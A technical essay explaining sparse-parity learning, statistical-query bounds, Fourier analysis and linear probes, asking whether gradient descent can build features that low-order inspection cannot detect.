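# Can gradient descent build internal structure that low-order inspection cannot see?

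## What does it mean for a feature to escape low-order inspection?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. During training, the network comes to compute *features*, which are properties of its input that help with the task, such as whether an image has a vertical edge in one corner or whether a verb is plural. Researchers look for features mostly with simple statistical tests, such as checking whether one number tends to rise with another or whether a weighted sum of measurements predicts the property. These tests cannot detect some features. The standard example is parity, meaning whether the number of minus signs in a chosen group of inputs is even or odd. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron, an early kind of network, cannot compute the parity of its inputs unless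 at least one of its internal units receives every input. Modern networks do learn parities, at least small ones, so a network may contain a feature even when simple tests find nothing.

### Networks, training and correlation

Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, in its section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes a network as a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers that the internal units produce are the *activations*, which vary with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

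Training requires a *loss*, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The *loss curve* plots the loss against the number of steps and is usually the first thing people check.

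The other basic tool is correlation. If two quantities are always +1 or −1, and each is +1 on half of all inputs, their correlation is the average of their product. This equals the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree (O'Donnell, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, 2021). A correlation of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree on exactly half of all inputs, the rate expected from random guessing.

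Let x₁ and x₂ be independent fair signs, and let the label be their product, which is +1 if the signs match and −1 if they differ. This is XOR ("exclusive or"), written with signs in place of truth values.

| x₁ | x₂ | label = x₁x₂ | x₁ × label | x₂ × label | x₁x₂ × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

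The entries under "x₁ × label" and "x₂ × label" sum to zero in each column. Someone who knows only x₁ can guess the label no better than chance. A linear fit does no better, because when x₁ and x₂ are independent fair signs, their least-squares weights equal their correlations with the label, and both correlations are zero. The product x₁x₂ predicts the label in every row.

Escaping low-order inspection is a stronger condition than the familiar one that no linear rule computes the function exactly. Poole and Mackworth give the example "if x then y else z". No weighted sum with a cutoff reproduces it, so logistic regression cannot fit it exactly. But if the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output equals y three times out of four, a correlation of one half, and the same holds for z. Checking the inputs one at a time would reveal both correlations, whereas for such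 inputs the output of XOR is uncorrelated with either input.

### Parity gives no partial credit

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies the general version, *k-sparse parity*. The input x is a list of n independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A secret set S of k positions is chosen at random, and the label χ_S(x) is the product of the signs at those positions. XOR is the case k = 2. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

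Suppose the secret set is {3, 7, 12} and a learner guesses {3, 7, 15}. We score the guess by multiplying its output by the label and averaging. The signs x₃ and x₇ each occur twice in the product, and a sign times itself is 1, so they cancel. This leaves x₁₂x₁₅, a product of two independent fair signs, which averages zero. So a guess with two of the three positions right agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as {20, 31, 44}, which has none right. The smaller guess {3, 7} also scores zero, because it leaves x₁₂, which averages zero.

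The argument works for any two sets S and T. The product of χ_S and χ_T is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the sets, and its average is zero unless S = T. Distinct parities are therefore called *orthogonal*. As Barak and colleagues note, this means that a learner that works by correlations gets no information from the score about which guessed positions are right until all of them are. Vaintrob (2025), in *The subset parity learning problem*, compares the search to a treasure hunt with a box whose "warmer" and "colder" answers are almost always random. Vaintrob adds that building up a parity from parities of smaller sets fails completely, since those are also uncorrelated with it.

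### Order and the Fourier expansion

Parities also supply a way to describe every other function of signs. O'Donnell's book rests on the theorem that any function f of n signs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with the sum over all 2ⁿ subsets S of the positions.

This is the *Fourier expansion* of f. The *Fourier coefficient* of f on S, written f̂(S), is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all inputs. For a balanced ±1 function, that average is the correlation of f with one parity. The majority vote of three signs, for instance, expands to ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. The squared coefficients of a ±1 function always add up to 1. In the majority vote, three quarters of that total comes from single inputs, while in a parity all of it comes from one set.

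The *order* of a function is the size of the smallest non-empty set of variables on which it has a non-zero coefficient. It matters for inspection because an inspector must consider that many variables jointly before any signal appears. Textbooks more often use *degree*, which *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines, in the usual way, as the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. A k-sparse parity has order and degree k. Three-bit majority has degree 3 but order 1, so an inspector can find some signal by looking at single variables.

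If f has order k, no rule that reads fewer than k variables can predict it better than a constant guess, however complicated the rule. If g is such a rule and T is the set of variables it reads, the Fourier expansion of g contains only parities of subsets of T. The average of f times g is the sum, over all sets, of the products of their coefficients. Every term is zero except the one for the empty set, which depends only on how often each function is +1. For a 20-bit parity, then, even a complete lookup table over 19 of the bits predicts no better than a coin flip. Cryptographers call this property correlation immunity and want it in some components of ciphers. The same calculation shows that f is uncorrelated with any polynomial of degree below k, such as a linear regression, even if the polynomial uses all n variables.

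A decision based on such a polynomial can still do better than chance. In the XOR table, the rule "answer −1 unless both inputs are −1" is right in three rows out of four, and it only requires a cutoff on the sum x₁ + x₂. The cutoff is a nonlinear step that acts on both inputs at once, and its Fourier expansion contains a coefficient of ½ on the pair. Ordinary fitting does not find this rule, because zero weights minimise both the squared and the logistic loss on balanced XOR data. Still, a unit that takes all the relevant inputs and applies a cutoff can correlate with their parity, and the hidden layers of neural networks consist of units much like that.

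### Three places to look

*Low-order inspection* here means any test that uses only correlations among a few variables at a time, or that predicts a property with a low-degree polynomial of the activations. Whether a feature escapes it depends on what the inspector examines.

Training curves show only loss and accuracy, so a feature is invisible in them while the weights move towards it and both measures stay flat. Barak and colleagues found long plateaus of this kind on sparse parity, followed by a rapid fall in error, and describe the progress during the plateaus as "invisible to loss and error metrics". The fall would be easy to see in a network with a single task, but with many tasks it can disappear into the average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports an experiment on a collection of sparse-parity tasks, some frequent and some rare, in which the loss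 on each task dropped sharply but at a different time. The drop in the weighted total was 22.6 times broader than the median drop for a single task. A smooth overall curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing was learned suddenly.

An inspector may instead ignore training and collect statistics on inputs and outputs. Whether a feature is invisible to this inspector depends exactly on its order, which depends on the distribution of inputs as much as on the function. The zeros in the calculations above come from fair and independent signs. If x₂ always equals x₁, the three-way parity x₁x₂x₃ reduces to x₃ and has order 1. If the signs are independent but each is +1 three quarters of the time, a three-way parity has a correlation of about 0.22 with each of its inputs.

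Inputs in real data often depend on one another. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, model this by treating the observed inputs as noisy copies of a few hidden signs, as when many genes respond to one biological programme. Suppose there are two hidden signs, 50 noisy copies of each, and a label equal to the product of the hidden signs. If each copy is wrong one time in ten, no single input correlates with the label, so the order is still 2. But 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs now have a correlation of 0.64 with the label, whereas plain XOR among 100 inputs would have only one correlated pair. The order tells an inspector how large a group of inputs to test, but not how many groups of that size correlate with the label. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that in their model, with a strong enough signal and a simplified layer-by-layer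 form of SGD, the number of examples needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Results about perfectly hidden parities apply to language or images only to the extent that the inputs there resemble independent fair coin flips, and often the resemblance is weak.

The last place to look is the network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the *linear probe*, now a standard tool for this. An examiner runs the finished network on labelled inputs, records the activations h of one layer, and fits a linear classifier that predicts the property of interest from the weighted sums Wh + b. Fitting the probe does not change the network, and Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at different points.

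A linear probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract a property, not how much information about it is present. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the danger in time to run. No layer of a network can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet probes tend to do better on deeper layers. Parity is the extreme case, because the raw input fully determines it but a linear probe fitted to that input performs at chance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) treats linear probes as the degree-1 member of a family of polynomial probes. A degree-2 probe can also use products of pairs, so it can exactly represent XOR, which is the product x₁x₂.

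Once a network has computed the parity, however, low-order inspection of its activations can detect it. For example, a network can compute XOR with two internal units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and the output h₁ + h₂ − 1. The activations are (2, 0) when both inputs are +1, (0, 2) when both are −1, and (0, 0) when the inputs differ, so the output is always x₁x₂. A linear probe on these two activations recovers XOR without error, and h₁ alone has a correlation of about 0.58 with the label. Detecting the feature from the inputs requires examining both together, whereas a single activation is enough.

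"Invisible in the activations" has to mean invisible to a stated family of probes at a stated layer. Lee and Kondor define the *probe-invisible subspace* of a set of linear probes as the directions in activation space that every probe in the set scores as zero. A feature along such a direction escapes because nobody fitted a probe in that direction, and one more linear probe would detect it. A feature that exists only as a product of two activations is harder to detect because no single direction corresponds to it.

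### High order is not rarity

People also call a feature hidden when it is merely rare, but the two conditions need different remedies. Two features of 20 fair bits show the difference. The parity of the bits is +1 on half of all inputs, so it varies as much as any yes-or-no feature can, yet it is uncorrelated with every smaller group of the bits. The conjunction, which is true only when all 20 bits are true, holds on one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. O'Donnell's formula for a function that picks out a single input gives the conjunction Fourier coefficients of the same tiny size on every subset of the bits, including single bits. After scaling for how rarely the conjunction is true, its correlation with each bit is about 0.001.

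More data will expose the conjunction. A correlation of 0.001 stands out from sampling noise after a few million examples, by which time the feature has appeared a few times, always with all 20 bits true. Deliberately constructed inputs would expose it sooner. More data of the same kind won't expose the parity if the inspector tests only groups of 19 or fewer bits, because the true correlation is zero. If the 20 bits are among 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20 to try. Yet Vaintrob explains that 200 noiseless examples contain ample information to find the right group algebraically, using the individual examples rather than their averages. A feature can also be both rare and of high order, such as a parity that affects the output only after an unusual phrase.

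SGD works with averages over examples, so at first sight it seems doubtful that training could learn a high-order feature at all. If it can, the next question is whether low-order tests of the network's internals can detect the learned feature. They may miss it, or computing the feature may make it readable by a linear probe, as in the two-unit XOR network.

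## Can gradient descent learn a function that has no low-order signal?

Gradient descent can learn parities of two, three or four bits with many kinds of network. The difficulty rises steeply as the number of bits grows. A handful of examples is enough to determine a hidden parity, but a learner that works with averages over examples needs a great many to find it.

### The gap between data and search

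A parity of 3 bits hidden among 50 has 19,600 candidate sets. Each noiseless example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 15 examples, fewer than one wrong set survives on average, and after 25, the chance that any survives is below one in a thousand. In general, about k log n examples determine a hidden set of k bits among n, which Barak and colleagues call the statistical limit of the problem.

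In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner sees only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. It submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns the average of q over all inputs and labels. The answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ, in whatever direction helps the learner least.

Such a learner cannot do much better than trying the candidates in turn. Because the label y is always +1 or −1, every query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x). The average of a(x) is the same whichever set is hidden. If the hidden set is S, the average of y·b(x) is the Fourier coefficient of b on S. The squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a coefficient of magnitude τ or more. For all the other sets, the average of a(x) is an answer within the oracle's tolerance. That answer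 therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, whatever the query. With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 of the 19,600 sets, so the learner may need 196 queries. In general, the number of queries must be at least of the order of τ² times the number of candidates, which grows as n^k for a fixed k.

SGD fits this description fairly well. Each entry of the gradient is an average, over the batch, of some function of a single example, so every weight supplies one query per step. The average over a batch of B examples has a sampling error of about 1/√B. For a batch of 1,024 that is 1/32, so each query can eliminate about a thousand candidates, and about 20 queries would satisfy the bound. A network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units has 500 first-layer weights, so it makes at least 500 queries in one step. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out SGD learning a 3-bit parity among 50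 inputs, though it doesn't guarantee that SGD will learn it.

### Why Gaussian elimination escapes the bound

A learner with access to individual examples can solve the noiseless problem as a system of linear equations. Let the bit 0 stand for +1 and the bit 1 for −1, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. The label of each example is then the sum of the products sᵢxᵢ modulo 2, which gives one linear equation in the 50 unknown bits sᵢ. Sixty random examples almost always contain 50 independent equations, and Gaussian elimination solves them in roughly 50³ = 125,000 elementary steps, regardless of the size of the hidden set.

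Elimination combines particular examples by adding their equations. No query in the SQ model can do this, because the oracle returns only averages over examples. But elimination is very sensitive to label noise. If one label in ten is wrong, an equation made by adding 25 others is right only 50.2% of the time, and elimination on 50 unknowns produces sums of about that length. The same noise affects averages far less, since it only lowers the correlation between the correct parity and the label from 1 to 0.8. Barak and colleagues found that SGD still learned sparse parities when a constant fraction of the labels was wrong. This is what one would expect of a learner that uses averages, but it is hard to reconcile with anything like elimination.

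### Experiments with ordinary training

Barak and colleagues tested parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits among 10, 20 and 30 inputs. They used fifteen architecture settings. Six were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, which applied either the ReLU function max(0, z) or the power z^k. Eight were single neurons whose unusual activation functions, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, let one neuron represent a parity. The last, which they call a PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs. They combined these settings with three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and trained with SGD on fresh examples at every step.

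Every combination met the criterion for success, which required at least 20% of 25 runs to classify 8,192 test examples without error for at least one of four learning rates. They did so within 100,000 steps. Two-layer networks with only k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the parity, also succeeded, as did a small Transformer (the architecture of today's language models) trained with the Adam optimiser, but these needed batches of at least 16. Training curves for 3 bits among 50 inputs also end at zero error.

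The criterion is lenient, since five good runs out of 25 at the best learning rate would pass. The experiments show that standard training can find a hidden parity without any hint that the target is sparse, but not that it does so reliably. The results are also hard to extrapolate to large inputs. On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent that rose with k, but Barak and colleagues saw the exponent increase on larger problems.

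Their theorem for two-layer ReLU networks is narrower, requiring an even k and an odd n that is large compared with k⁴. The network must have a width r of about k·2^k, up to a logarithmic factor, and its first-layer weights must start as random signs in a particular symmetric arrangement. Training uses batches of about n^k log n fresh examples and the hinge loss, which reaches zero once an output has the correct sign by a sufficient margin. Under these conditions, SGD brings the expected loss below any chosen ε in at most on the order of k³r²n/ε² steps. Averaging over such large batches makes the gradient precise enough for a single step to pick out the relevant positions, through a small difference between gradient entries called a Fourier gap.

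So the proof does not explain the runs that succeeded with a batch size of one or those that started from Gaussian weights. It also does not cover the example of 3 bits among 50, because k is odd and n is even. Barak and colleagues proved success at any batch size only for an idealised PolyNet, in which each factor takes as input a separate block containing exactly one relevant position.

### Fixed features are not enough

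A network might learn parity without building new features. Its random hidden units already compute many nonlinear functions of the input, and training could find the right weighted sum of them. Kernel methods work this way, fitting a linear function of fixed features. The neural tangent kernel, a standard approximation for very wide networks, is one of them.

Weighted sums of a small set of fixed features cannot fit every parity. The 19,600 candidate parities in the running example are orthogonal functions, and 100 fixed features span at most 100 dimensions. On average, weighted sums of those features can therefore explain at most 100/19,600 of a parity's variation, or about half a percent. Barak and colleagues state the limit as a theorem that follows from earlier work. Suppose there are D features, scaled so that the feature vector has length at most 1, and the fitted weights have length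 at most R. If D·R² is smaller than ε² times the number of candidate sets, then for at least one k-sparse parity every such fit has a hinge loss above 1 − ε. For comparison, a constant output of zero has a loss of 1. In the running example with ε = 0.1, the theorem applies when D·R² is below 196.

SGD can train a network of 10 hidden units to compute whichever of 19,600 possible parities the experimenter chooses. The units cannot have supplied the answer to every one of these parities at initialization, so training must have changed them to represent the relevant inputs.

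### Fewer examples, more units, repeated data

Since 2022, theorists have brought the proven resource requirements close to the SQ bound. Most of the early progress was on XOR. According to the comparison in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a 2020 proof by Ji and Telgarsky needed about n² examples and n⁸ hidden units. In 2023, Glasgow proved that SGD on a ReLU network can learn XOR with about n examples and a number of hidden units that grows only as a power of log n.

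Kou and colleagues then studied learning parities of any fixed order k with sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold. They proved that it needs only about n^(k−1) examples, whereas the theorem of Barak and colleagues had implied n^(k+1). For 3 bits among 50, that is 2,500 examples instead of 6.25 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The n^(k−1) examples match the SQ bound of n^k queries because each example contributes to one query for every input weight of a hidden unit.

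Their network has units that compute z^k, and the solution that training approximates is easy to write down for XOR:

(x₁ + x₂)² + (−x₁ − x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (−x₁ + x₂)² = 8x₁x₂

The squares x₁² and x₂² cancel and leave the product. For larger k, combining the 2^k sign patterns on the relevant inputs likewise leaves only their product. This set-up is rather favourable, because the designer must know k to choose the activation function, and the output weights stay fixed during training.

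Kou and colleagues also list results that use fewer examples but more of other resources. Edelman and colleagues used wide networks in which each unit initially connects to only s inputs. Suzuki and colleagues used mean-field Langevin dynamics, a form of noisy gradient descent on extremely wide networks. The table treats k and the permitted error as fixed and omits constants and logarithms.

| Result | Training method | Hidden units | Examples | Steps |
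|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | SGD, ReLU units | 2^k | n^(k+1) | n |
| Edelman and colleagues | SGD, sparse starting weights | (n/s)^k | s^(k−1)·n² | constant |
| Suzuki and colleagues | mean-field Langevin dynamics | e^n | n | e^n |
| Kou and colleagues | sign SGD, z^k units | 2^k | n^(k−1) | log n |

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give a formula for trading width against data. In their idealised model, a learner cannot change its first layer until some gradient entry rises above the noise. They prove that the number of examples times the effective width must reach about n^(k−1), again 2,500 in the running example, before a hidden parity becomes detectable. Effective width counts the substantially different functions that the hidden units compute, so a thousand near-copies of one unit add almost nothing to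 it. Barak and colleagues had already found that widening networks gave diminishing returns on a parity of 3 bits among 40.

The construction that Singh and colleagues use shows most clearly how a larger signal requires a wider network. Each hidden unit reads a pool of s inputs, and its gradient reveals a relevant position if the pool contains all k − 1 other relevant positions. The size of this signal is about s^(−(k−1)/2). For k = 3, units that read all 50 inputs give a signal of about 1/50, while pools of 10 give about 1/10, which a much coarser average can detect. However, the smaller pools must be about 25 times as numerous, up to a logarithmic factor, to be sure of covering every pair of positions. A few units are enough to represent the hidden set once training has found it, so the extra width is needed only for the search.

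Reusing examples can also reduce the amount of data needed. Barak and colleagues found that SGD with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, could learn from a fixed set of far fewer than n^k examples. The network first memorised the training set and began to classify new inputs correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Reuse also makes the comparison with statistical queries less exact, because errors in successive averages come from the same examples and are no longer independent.

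More distinct data can even hurt when the number of steps is limited. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained Transformers and plain multi-layer networks on parities of half the input bits. A Transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples, seeing each one about 320 times, did better than one twice as wide, trained for twice as many steps on 240,000 examples, seeing each one about 21 times. With the larger data set, accuracy was low on the training examples too, so the extra data had slowed optimisation rather than caused overfitting. The effect shrank but did not vanish when Paren let the number of steps grow with the data.

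The plain networks improved steadily with more data, and on the hardest parities they scaled better than the Transformers. This seems to conflict with a 2025 theorem by Han and Ghoshdastidar, cited by Paren, that a single attention head can efficiently identify the relevant bits but a plain network with equivalent parameters cannot. Paren's comparison cannot settle whether attention has this advantage, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

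### Hints that lower the order

All of these results assume independent fair inputs and labels that give only the final parity. Cornacchia and Massoulié ran their noisy-copies model with a parity of three hidden signs. Once there were enough inputs, adding more hardly changed the number of examples needed, but that number rose as the noise in the copies approached one half.

Extra supervision can also lower the order. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a language model had to write a chain of 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair was free, and the second had to equal the 3-bit parity of that free bit, one input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct outputs.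 The reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone.

They then revealed most of each solution and had the model complete the rest, hiding more as it improved. With only the last pair missing, a random guess is right half the time. By trying both values of the free bit, the model can learn that changing it always changes the correct second bit. It then has to learn a parity of two unknown bits instead of three. With this method the model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations. This suggests that a high-order task may be learnable in practice if the training data happen to expose intermediate steps.

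### Parities of many bits

Without such help, the number of steps soon becomes impractical. The 20-bit parity among 100 inputs has 5 × 10²⁰ candidate sets. If every gradient entry is an average over a million examples, each query eliminates at most about a million sets, and a network with a million weights would still need at least on the order of 500 million steps to satisfy the SQ bound. Kearns proved that when the set may have any size, no SQ algorithm can learn the class in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. *The subset parity learning problem* presents a version of this result as a guessing game in which the chance of training a network to even 51% accuracy is exponentially small in n.

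These results assume that the learner does not know the set. If the set were fixed in advance, a designer could build the answer into the starting weights, and the counting argument would not apply. According to Paren's summary, Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that training one-hidden-layer ReLU networks fails even on fixed parities, with guarantees that strengthen exponentially in k.

Gradient descent can face an obstacle even when the loss has no bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs or small groups through multiplication and can represent any parity. They proved that from every imperfect setting of the weights, some path leads to a lower loss without first going uphill. But around a half-learned parity of n bits, the loss is so flat that the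 first n/2 or so orders of its expansion give no downhill direction, so the gradient gives almost no indication of where the descending path lies.

Tests of new optimisers have used only small orders. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), which proposes a modified gradient step to shorten grokking, uses functions that depend on 2 bits among 400, 3 among 100 and 4 among 50. The last has the most candidate subsets, at 230,300.

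### How gradient descent can imitate other learners

A result by Abbe and Sandon (2020) seems to contradict all this. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, they proved that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, then some polynomial-size neural network trained by SGD can learn it too. Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities of any order in polynomial time, so a suitable network trained by SGD can also learn them.

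The proof sets up the network as a computer, with some of its weights serving as memory. The network is wired so that the SGD update on each example changes the memory exactly as one step of the imitated algorithm would. A couple of random bits given with each input let it imitate randomised algorithms. The network can also imitate a general procedure that searches for a good learner, so it need not be built for one particular algorithm.

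Which of the two theories applies depends on numerical precision. In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed that gradient descent with very large batches and coarse arithmetic can do no more than an SQ algorithm. With fine enough arithmetic, it can match any learner that sees individual examples, at any batch size, and the precision required grows only in proportion to the batch size. Precision matters because one example shifts an average over B examples by about 1/B. If the error in the gradient is smaller than this shift, a specially designed network can recover information about individual examples from the average. Larger errors hide that information, so the network can use only the average itself.

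Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has errors far below 1/1,024, so precision alone would not rule out the imitation at common batch sizes. The greater difficulty is that the construction needs memory and logic that a standard random start does not provide. The universality theorem shows only that suitable starting weights exist, so it gives little reason to expect a conventionally trained network to learn a 20-bit parity by elimination.

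When some labels are wrong, even the specially built network is not known to learn parities efficiently, because it can only imitate an efficient learner and none is known. Researchers in cryptography and learning theory have assumed since the early 1990s that learning a parity from noisy labels is hard, as *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) recounts. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) describes the problem as widely conjectured to be hard even when the share of wrong labels is only about 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 inputs. Sparse parities are easier because a learner can try all the candidate sets, but the time this takes again grows as n^k.

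The SQ lower bound is a theorem about learners that use noisy averages, so no new algorithm can overturn it. The claim that noisy parity is hard for every possible algorithm is a conjecture, and conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, reported that OpenAI said in October 2026 that its models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That hypothesis is a different, widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles.

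## What is changing inside the network while the loss stays flat?

Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that SGD solves sparse parity by strengthening the relevant inputs a little at each step until the network's answers change, rather than by wandering at random until the weights happen to compute the right parity. A single training curve cannot distinguish these explanations, because both processes would produce a long plateau and then a sudden fall in error.

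### Evidence against random search

Suppose a learner searched for 3 relevant bits among 50 by guessing one of the 19,600 possible sets at random at each step. Its chance of success would never change, so the first step would be the most likely time to succeed. In a million runs, about 51 would succeed on the first guess and about 50,000 within the first 1,000. Barak and colleagues ran a million random trials of SGD, and none finished far sooner than the median, though some took much longer.

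The starting weights also mattered more than the random batches. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different batches followed similar loss curves and finished at similar times, while runs with different starting weights varied widely. If SGD reached solutions through sampling noise, the batches should have mattered most.

A random walk through weight settings would be even slower than one through a list of sets. The share of settings near a solution shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever the size of the hidden set, but the training times that Barak and colleagues measured depended strongly on that size. Random search would also benefit from width, because a network with a thousand times as many hidden units would make a thousand times as many guesses. But in networks of up to three million units, extra width brought diminishing returns and mainly prevented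 unusually slow runs.

### The signal in the first gradient

The alternative requires the gradient to contain information about which inputs are relevant, even though no single input correlates with the label. The nonlinearity of the hidden units provides this information, and one unit is enough to show how.

Take a ReLU unit with output ŷ = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), and let every weight start at 1. Let n be odd, so that the sum is never zero. Barak and colleagues use the *correlation loss* −yŷ, which rewards large outputs on inputs whose label y is +1. On one example, the slope of this loss with respect to wᵢ is −yxᵢ if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. The average slope over all inputs is therefore

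gᵢ = −E[χ_S(x) · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0)],

where E stands for the average, and the last factor is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

If position i belongs to the hidden set S, then xᵢ occurs twice in the product and cancels, which leaves the parity of the other k − 1 relevant inputs. If i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the product is a parity of k + 1 inputs. So each gradient entry is, up to sign, a Fourier coefficient of the cutoff function, of order k − 1 for relevant inputs and k + 1 for irrelevant ones. The cutoff function equals ½ + ½Maj(x), where Maj is the majority vote of all n signs, so these coefficients are half those of Maj.

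For n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, the entry for x₁ depends on the correlation between x₂ and the majority vote. The vote depends on x₂ only when the other four signs split two against two, which happens in 6 of their 16 arrangements, so the correlation is 6/16 = 3/8. The entry for x₃ depends on the correlation between x₁x₂x₃ and the vote. The vote depends on x₁ only when the other four signs split evenly, and x₂ equals x₃ in two of those six splits and differs from it in four, so the correlation is (2 − 4)/16 = −1/8. Halving both values and restoring the minus sign gives the two gradient entries.

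| Weight | Product after cancelling | Average gradient | Change in weight with a step size of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (relevant) | x₂ | −3/16 | +3/16 |
| w₂ (relevant) | x₁ | −3/16 | +3/16 |
| w₃, w₄, w₅ (irrelevant) | x₁x₂ times that input | +1/16 | −1/16 |

One exact gradient step raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three. The loss function does not specify which inputs matter, and the unit treats all five inputs alike at the start. The two groups of weights change differently because a majority vote correlates more strongly with a single sign than with a product of three.

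This difference is the Fourier gap on which the large-batch theorem relies. Barak and colleagues define a function as having a gap of γ at S if its coefficient on every set made by removing one position from S is at least γ larger in absolute value than its coefficient on every set made by adding one position to S. The cutoff function in the example has a gap of 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8. Anyone who can estimate every gradient entry to within γ/2 can find S, since the k entries of largest magnitude belong to the relevant inputs.

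In general, the majority vote's coefficients of order k − 1 are (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as those of order k + 1. With 4 relevant inputs among 51, the ratio is about 16, but both entries are tiny, at about 0.00115 and 0.00007. The gap between them shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). Sampling error falls only as one over the square root of the number of examples, so finding S from a single gradient takes about n^(k−1) examples.

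For odd k, the signal is zero in this set-up. Flipping every input sign flips the majority vote but doesn't change a parity of an even number of signs, so the two are uncorrelated. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the sum breaks this symmetry. This explains why the theorem for ReLU networks in the previous section requires an even k, and why the experiments on 3-bit parities needed biases.

### From a faint signal to a solution

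Training can make steady progress even though hardly any individual step looks useful. With 4 relevant inputs among 51 and batches of 128, the sampling error in one gradient entry is about 0.06, more than 50 times the signal. Over many steps, a consistent signal adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random errors add up only in proportion to its square root. If the weights stay close to their starting values, the accumulated signal overtakes the accumulated noise after about 3,000 steps and is about three times as large as the noise after 30,000.

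After finding the relevant inputs, the network must still learn to combine its units, because a single ReLU unit cannot compute a parity. Barak and colleagues separate these two stages in their theorem. After the single large-batch step, in which weight decay also erases the starting weights, training freezes the first layer and adjusts only the output weights. This second problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima. Ordinary training changes both layers at once and computes each gradient from weights that earlier steps have already changed.

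To test whether the same signal exists in more ordinary conditions, Barak and colleagues calculated exact gradients for small inputs by averaging over every possible input. With 15-bit inputs and Gaussian or uniform starting weights, a fair share of the initializations had gaps about as large as the majority vote's. They also trained a single neuron with a sine activation. Its gap started positive and grew during training, which their theory does not explain. They suspect that drift away from the starting weights can also do harm, and that this explains why scaling worsens on larger problems.

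### Why the error stays near one half

The *disjoint-PolyNet*, an idealised PolyNet with one relevant input per block, shows how the signal can reinforce itself. Barak and colleagues could follow its training exactly, without estimating any Fourier gaps.

In a parity of 4 bits with 100 inputs in each block, suppose all weights start at 1. Under the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three. The four relevant weights therefore share one value v, which grows at the rate v³. Growth is slow while the weights are small and becomes much faster as they increase. The solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at time t = ½. The weights reach v after a fraction 1 − 1/v² of the total training time.

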